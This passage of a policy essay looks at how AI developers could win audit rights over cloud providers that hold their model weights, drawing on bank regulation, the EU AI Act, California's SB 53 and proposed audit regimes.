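A developer's position is strongest with suppliers that need it more than it needs them. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's yearly commitment at 39% of revenue for Akamai, a network company that also offers cloud services, and about 23 times revenue for Nscale, a data-centre company. Such suppliers would find it very hard to refuse an inspection. OpenAI already dictates terms to consultants and similar suppliers. Its *Professional services security measures* apply to every system and person at the supplier that handles OpenAI's confidential data. The three hyperscalers are in the opposite position, since each depends on Anthropic for less than 5% of its revenue. That measure understates Anthropic's importance to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, because Amazon's revenue includes its shops. Sean calculates that Anthropic's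 minimum commitment was about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business that AWS had under contract in September.

The hyperscalers also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A serious dispute with a provider would put those sales at risk. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in new financing, in instalments that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes up under their commercial agreements. All three hyperscalers also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete, as Forlini notes.

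Investment could make a provider more willing to be audited, though. Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If a technician at AWS sold Claude's weights to a competitor, Amazon would lose a great deal as a shareholder. A $10 million audit would be cheap insurance for a holding of that size. Amazon's stake also makes its leadership less likely to order such a theft, which was the case Oliver Habryka worried about. These incentives are weaker for Microsoft, whose investment in Anthropic is smaller.

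The best time to ask for an audit right is before signing. Anthropic has already signed its main contracts, but it keeps enlarging them, and each enlargement gives it something to trade for audit rights. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between its prospectus of 26 October and the amended version a week later.

Anthropic is also planning its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five-year leases, according to Forlini. Outside partners will provide the buildings and power and manage the sites, so people who don't work for Anthropic will still be near the weights. But Anthropic can require cameras, escorts and inspections in those agreements from the start, and no bank or hospital will have data in the same hall that needs protecting from Anthropic's auditors.

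### A joint audit by AI developers

AI developers could also audit a provider together, as the banks do. In Deutsche Börse's illustration, an audit takes 100 units of the provider's effort, 80 of which are the same for every customer. A joint audit by four developers would therefore take 80 + 4 × 20 = 160 units of the provider's effort instead of 400, and 40 units of each developer's effort instead of 100.

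Fewer than four developers may be available to share an audit. Google, Microsoft and Amazon don't need an audit right over their own clouds, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts that AIStockWire has counted. Both rent from Amazon, and a joint audit by these two would take 120 units instead of 200. The common part of the audit may also be smaller than it is for banks, because developers can have separate halls with different chips. If only 50 units were common, a joint audit by four developers would take the provider 250 units.

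A joint audit would mainly save developers money, and cost is probably not the obstacle. Each developer would first need an audit right in its own contract, as members of the banks' Collaborative Cloud Audit Group do. Competition law limits how far developers can pursue that right together.

Competitors may buy jointly, but authorities look more closely as the buyers' combined market share grows. Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if that share is no more than 15%. OpenAI and Anthropic might well exceed that, depending on how an authority defined the market. Exceeding it wouldn't make a joint request illegal, and a request for better security is easier to defend than one for lower prices. The developers' most effective threat would be an agreement that none of them will buy until the provider gives in,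 but an authority could treat that as a boycott. Banks never needed such an agreement because the law separately forbids each of them to sign a contract without audit rights.

The audit itself could also break competition law. Auditors who count the processors in a hall learn how much computing a developer has, and they might guess from the delivery dates when it will train its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic can't let each other's employees learn this. A single outside auditor, like the German insurers', would suit them better than the banks' shared teams. The auditor could tell each developer about its own machines and give all of them the findings on matters like staff access and the disposal of disks.

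An outside firm would also make it easier to protect the provider's secrets. Google has good reason to keep OpenAI's engineers from seeing its newest chips or learning how many it has reserved for its own Gemini models. It would have less reason to refuse an auditor who works for neither company and has signed a confidentiality agreement. If Google still insists on approving the firm, the developers should at least choose the samples and the questions.

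Cloud providers that build their own models could promise to protect a developer's weights as well as they protect their own. CoreWeave has to protect OpenAI's data as rigorously as its own. If Google made the same promise for Claude's weights, an auditor could check it by comparing their protection with Gemini's. The developer wouldn't have to define good security in advance, and its protection would improve whenever Google improved its own. The promise wouldn't help against a theft ordered by Google's leadership, because Google doesn't need to protect Gemini from its own leadership.

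### Borrowing the banks' rights

A developer may also be able to get inspectors into its cloud provider's buildings by selling to banks. Suppose a German bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic to check payments for fraud, and Anthropic runs the model on the machines of a hyperscaler, which is therefore its subcontractor. If the fraud checks are a critical or important function, DORA requires the bank's contract with Anthropic to include an audit clause.

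Delegated Regulation 2025/532, which supplements DORA and has been in force since July 2025, sets the conditions for such subcontracting. The bank must first assess whether Anthropic can select and supervise its subcontractors. The contract must make Anthropic responsible for the hyperscaler's part of the service and require Anthropic to monitor it. The hyperscaler must grant the bank and the authorities the same rights of access, inspection and audit that Anthropic grants them.

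Anthropic would therefore have to ask the hyperscaler for an audit clause, this time with a law to support the request. The bank has little reason to compromise, since Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The hyperscaler might not object much, because it already grants these rights to banks that rent from it directly.

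However, the rights would belong to the bank and the authorities. Anthropic could not use them, decide what the auditors examined or demand to see their report. Some of the bank's questions would still help Anthropic, because the machines that check the bank's payments also hold Claude's weights and both companies would like to know who can log in to them. But the bank is worried about its payment data and interruptions, so it has no particular reason to spend its auditors' time on how fast someone could copy two terabytes out of the building. It also could not inspect the clusters where Anthropic trains unreleased models, because those clusters are not part of the service.

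The duty to monitor is more useful to the developer. Anthropic can't credibly promise a bank that it will supervise a hyperscaler without information from that hyperscaler, so it could ask for access logs, test results and an audit right in its own name. The regulation doesn't oblige the hyperscaler to grant Anthropic that right, but the request would be reasonable, and the two companies would be negotiating the bank's audit clause anyway.

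Anthropic could also share an audit with the bank. DORA lets a bank appoint an outside auditor, and Anthropic could pay the same firm to examine the security of the weights during the same visit. The hyperscaler would have to agree to the wider scope and waive confidentiality so that the firm could report to Anthropic. That is a smaller concession than allowing a separate audit, because the auditors would already be on site.

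The hyperscaler can avoid all this if the bank buys Claude through the hyperscaler's cloud. The bank's contract with the hyperscaler would already include the audit clause, so Anthropic would have no reason to ask for one on the bank's behalf. A hyperscaler that refused Anthropic's request might therefore keep the bank as a customer and also take a share of the sale.

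## Should the law require audit rights for AI developers?

There is a good case for legally requiring audits of the places that hold the most dangerous models' weights, because a theft could harm many people outside the developer's contracts. But simply copying the banks' rule would leave a large gap. It would require Anthropic to obtain an audit clause from Google, but it would not cover Google's own models, which Google can keep in its own buildings without any contract.

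### What existing AI laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to providing a legal basis for an audit right. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 55 does not limit this duty to infrastructure that the developer owns, so it should also apply when the model's weights are held in a rented data centre. *Recital 115*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the duty, lists model theft among the threats and physical access controls among the possible protections.

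However, the duty rests on the developer alone. Article 55 gives the developer no right to enter a cloud provider's building and requires no particular term in their contract. A developer could still cite the article in negotiations and argue that it needs evidence from the provider to judge whether the protection is adequate. The provider could reply that its SOC 2 report is enough, and Article 55 doesn't settle which of them is right. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

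Developers can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) set a "Security Goal" stating which kinds of attackers their protections should stop. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains that these protections must cover unreleased weights and insider threats.

The Code comes closer to an audit right than the Act does, but it does not require an audit clause. Its security measures apply to model weights in a cloud provider's data centre, and they include restricting physical access to data centres and regularly inspecting them for unauthorised people or devices. A developer that rents its machines can't do this without the provider's permission. But the Code doesn't require the developer to carry out the inspections itself, so the developer could leave them to the provider and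 accept the provider's word. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company, and must do what they have published. The rule covers a cloud provider's technician whether or not the technician counts as an insider, so it avoids the argument between Oliver Habryka and Anthropic over who does. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can lawfully publish that it doesn't protect against certain attackers. It also doesn't require developers to include any particular terms in their contracts with cloud providers.

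In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety information and undergo independent verification. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, which could suspend SB 53. The duties described in the analysis fall on developers, with no mention of cloud hosts or the terms of hosting contracts. The firm expects the obligations to extend to businesses that buy AI, whereas a cloud audit right would have to cover the developer's suppliers.

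Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed two days before the draft appeared, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. It addresses what a model can do rather than who can copy it, and it disclaims mandatory licensing. A dispute over export controls may affect security more. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on two Anthropic models that summer, Anthropic agreed in return to work towards an industry-wide security standard, according to Spencer Fane. Such a standard could cover cloud hosts, but the agreement binds only Anthropic.

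### Why designating AI companies would protect banks

British MPs have proposed using financial regulation to oversee AI companies. In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster. The Treasury designated four large cloud and technology providers in July and five other companies in November, but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

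Following the recommendation in full would still do little to protect model weights. Suppose the Treasury designated Anthropic because several British banks used Claude to detect fraud. The regulators would want to know how long the fraud checks could stop without disrupting payments, and whether the banks' data was safe. If someone copied Claude's weights without interrupting the service or touching the banks' data, the banks would not suffer the kind of harm the regime exists to prevent.

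One of the UK rules might help indirectly. It requires a designated company to take reasonable steps to make its essential suppliers cooperate, so Anthropic could cite it when asking its cloud providers for information. But the request would have to concern services to UK financial firms, which would exclude the machines that train unreleased models.

### Why developers may do too little on their own

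The best argument for leaving security to the market is that developers already have strong reasons to protect weights that were so expensive to produce. This is partly right, but a developer would bear only part of the damage from a theft. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as chemicals, nuclear power and health care. Several exist because companies invest too little when a security failure would mostly hurt other people. For example, more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility, and those near a facility would suffer most if its security failed.

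Suppose audits cost a developer $5 million a year and lower the yearly chance that its model is stolen from 1% to 0.9%. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the audits save it $2 million a year on average, so it has no financial reason to pay for them. If the theft would also do $10 billion of damage to other people, perhaps through cyberattacks using the model, the total saving is $12 million a year, more than twice the cost of the audits. Nobody knows the real figures. But whenever outsiders bear much of the loss, skipping audits can make business sense for a developer and still be bad for everyone else.

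Customers can't correct this by choosing the safest developer, because they can't see how well each one protects its weights. They may not even know about past thefts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and think there are probably many similar cases that aren't public.

A developer that insists on an audit clause may lose scarce processors to a competitor that doesn't ask for one, and an agreement among developers to insist on one together could be an illegal boycott. A law requiring audit clauses for all developers would remove both difficulties.

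A law could also cover cloud providers that would never agree to audits voluntarily. Suppose a developer keeps its model weights with three providers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a theft. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then about 3%. If two providers accept audits that cut their risk to 0.1% each, the combined risk falls only to about 1.2%, because the third provider still accounts for most of it. If audits work equally well at the third, the combined risk falls to about 0.3%.

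### What other industries' rules suggest

The regimes that Mitch and colleagues examined provide some evidence that inspecting companies works better than trusting them. Under HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, officials at first relied mainly on health-care companies to assess themselves. When officials began to audit a sample of these companies, they found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. Defence contractors also vouched for their own security until audits in 2019 found problems such as missing multifactor authentication. Many now have to undergo an outside assessment.

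These cases show that audits uncover neglected rules, but not that they prevent thefts. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes produced the best security because too little data was public. They also interviewed few current employees of AI developers, who would know best what an audit might miss.

From these cases they derive four approaches to securing frontier AI. The ratings in the table are their own judgements rather than measurements:

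| Approach | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry | Role of cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High | Developers assess their infrastructure and suppliers; officials visit sites |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Builds on an existing approval programme for cloud services |
| Industry-led certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low | No specific role |
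| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | May join research and information-sharing |

Under the first and strictest approach, a federal institute could fine a developer $10 million or more for a critical failure, add perhaps $5 million for each day it continued, and halt the training of new models. The total fines might be capped at 2% of the developer's yearly revenue. The institute's inspectors could visit the developer's sites, but if a site belonged to Amazon, the proposal would not require Amazon, as the host, to let them in.

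The second approach extends FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government agencies. FedRAMP binds cloud providers, which can lose government business if they stop complying, but it protects the government's use of the cloud. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can sell models through approved clouds without applying all of FedRAMP's controls to their own development environments. Weights could therefore be poorly protected where the developer trains new models, even if they are well protected where an agency uses them.

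### How deep an audit should go

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts audit frontier developers, with access to confidential information and staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions:

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Evidence bearing on the security of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Little beyond the company's own statements |
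| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Security documents, past incidents, interviews with staff |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Any system or process in the company, with continuous monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Short-notice inspections of buildings, remote attestation, destructive tests of sample chips |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only level 4 is designed to withstand determined deception. It was not feasible when they wrote in January 2026, but they thought it might become feasible in late 2027 with enough investment. Auditors can therefore check who can enter a hall now, but detecting a theft ordered by a cloud provider's leadership would require methods that may not exist yet.

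Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware as well as models and management, and they warn that access to the hardware could be a weak link. However, they propose auditing only developers, which leaves out companies that only run other people's models. To inspect a rented data hall at short notice, an auditor would still need the cloud provider's permission, which an agreement with the developer can't provide.

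The proposal also assumes that any deception would come from the audited company. When a developer rents a data centre, it wants the auditor to find problems, but the host might want to hide them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. If auditors treated a host's refusal the same way, the developer would get the bad report for a decision it had opposed.

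### Four ways to write the law

The most direct option is to copy DORA and put the duty on the customer. A developer could keep a covered model's weights only with a provider that accepted audits, and an AI regulator would penalise developers that broke the rule. This could work even while processors are scarce. In the earlier example of Amazon's contract with Anthropic, Amazon would be certain to lose the $110 million a year if it refused audits, while allowing them would cost it only $10 million. Because the duty works through contracts, it could also apply to data centres abroad.

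The main weakness of a legal duty to secure audit rights is that some cloud providers compete with their customers. If the law forbade Anthropic to use a provider that refused auditors, a competing provider could force Anthropic off its machines by refusing them. Banks rarely face this danger because hyperscalers don't usually compete with them. The duty also wouldn't cover companies that host their own models. Lawmakers could fix that by requiring anyone who sells a model to show an independent audit of every site that holds its weights.

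Another option is to require cloud providers to admit qualified auditors whenever they host a covered model, including one of their own. A provider could then no longer hurt a competitor by refusing to admit its auditors, and a regulator could fine the provider directly. Somebody would have to decide which auditors were qualified, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

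This option is difficult to apply across borders, because a European law can't compel access to facilities in Virginia. The United States is the obvious place to adopt it, since all three hyperscalers have their headquarters there.

Public authorities could instead inspect the providers, as financial authorities do in the EU. Officials could examine a provider that hosts its own model, and may know things that private auditors don't. Mitch and colleagues point out that some government teams use classified intelligence to imitate foreign attackers. One team also spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

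The number of inspectors this option requires depends on how many sites need inspecting. If covered weights were at 50 sites, and four inspectors spent two weeks at each site twice a year, the work would take 800 inspector-weeks, or about 18 full-time inspectors. That number is small, but the inspectors would need rare skills, and governments don't always maintain such teams. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while reported incidents rose substantially.

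The cheapest option is voluntary certification, in which an industry body sets standards and publishes a list of the hosts that meet them. The American electricity industry's reliability standards were also voluntary for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them, so Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. A theft of model weights might never become public, so it might not prompt a stricter law as the blackout did.

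| Design | Who can enforce it | Main cost | Does it cover a provider's own model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the developer | AI regulator, against the developer | Audits and harder negotiations | Only if the duty attaches to the model |
| Duty on the provider to admit auditors | Regulator, and developers if the law lets them sue | Audits and a system for accrediting auditors | Yes |
| Direct public oversight | Public authority, against the provider | Specialist public inspectors | Yes |
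| Voluntary certification | Industry body, by withdrawing the certificate | Assessments of those that join | Only if the provider joins |

The duty on providers fits the problem best because it deals with both refusals and self-hosting and doesn't require the government to hire many inspectors. A duty on developers would be easier for the EU to adopt, because Article 55 already makes them responsible for protecting the model's infrastructure. If the EU attached that duty to the model, it could also cover models that Google or Microsoft sold in Europe but kept in the United States.

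### Would the auditors become a target?

Each audit increases the number of people who know where the model weights are stored, who guards them and which protections don't work. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit an auditor than to break into a large cloud provider. Brundage and colleagues accept that giving auditors deep access could expose valuable secrets to theft or sabotage.

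Auditors don't need the weights or the keys to them, however. They can test the protections with a dummy model and read sensitive records on the provider's premises, using computers the provider controls. The provider can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

A law could even reduce the number of people who learn these secrets. If four developers each sent a different team of five auditors to each of three providers, 60 people would learn them. If the law let one accredited team of five examine each provider for all the developers, only 15 would. Each of the 15 would know more, so they would need careful vetting. These precautions should prevent most accidental leaks, but they are less reliable against a spy on the team. That is a reason to use public inspectors with security clearances at the few sites that foreign states most want to spy on.

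### Would audits endanger other customers?

A hospital that rents space in the same data centre has not agreed to let an AI company's auditors in. Its data could leak, or an auditor could disrupt its service by mistake. Banks' auditors pose the same risks, and DORA handles them by letting the bank and the provider agree on another form of assurance. An AI law could do the same, with an independent examiner searching any shared system.

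The risk that an audit exposes other customers' data should be smaller for frontier AI in one respect. A large developer may fill an entire hall with its own accelerators, where an auditor would find no other customer's records. But the provider's login system, internal network and key storage may serve thousands of customers, and an intruder could get access to the weights through them. The law would have to let auditors test these shared systems without seeing other customers' data, which would make the tests slower and less complete.

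### Would paperwork replace better protection?

If security engineers spend a month preparing for an audit, they have less time for other work, such as building a limit on how fast data can leave the facility. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules can treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise. Rules also go out of date. The US government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. Rules for AI developers could go out of date sooner, because AI hardware changes much faster than chemical plants do.

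The law should set the result that a provider must achieve and let the provider choose the method. The payment card industry's security standard allows a company to use a different protection if the company can show that it meets the same objective. An AI law could likewise let remote attestation replace the checks that it performs better than an on-site inspector. Providers with better hardware would then face fewer inspections, which would give providers a reason to invest in technical protection. Inspectors would still have to look for physical tampering, which attestation doesn't detect.

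Lawmakers could also give the rules an expiry date to force a review, but Congress may fail to renew rules that are still needed. The government has been unable to enforce the chemical plant rules since their legal authority expired in 2023.

### Would the cost protect the largest companies?

A $1 million audit would take 5% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 million a year, but only 0.002% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Small defence contractors report that security rules keep them out of government work, according to Mitch and colleagues. An expensive audit duty could also keep new AI developers out of the market, along with the small cloud companies that compete with the largest providers.

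A revenue threshold would remove most of this burden. If the duty applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, as in the federal draft, a $1 million audit would cost a covered developer at most 0.2% of its revenue. Small cloud companies could commission one audit and share the result with all the developers they serve. But a company below the threshold may have a very dangerous model, and its low revenue wouldn't deter thieves.

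Mitch and colleagues suggest basing the rules on the computing power used in training, with the strictest rules above 10^26 operations. That threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers get better results from the same computing power. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by what it can do, and include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. This measure is harder to apply but reflects the risk more closely. The law could use capability to decide which models need an audit and revenue to decide how much of the bill the developer pays, with public money covering the rest for small companies.
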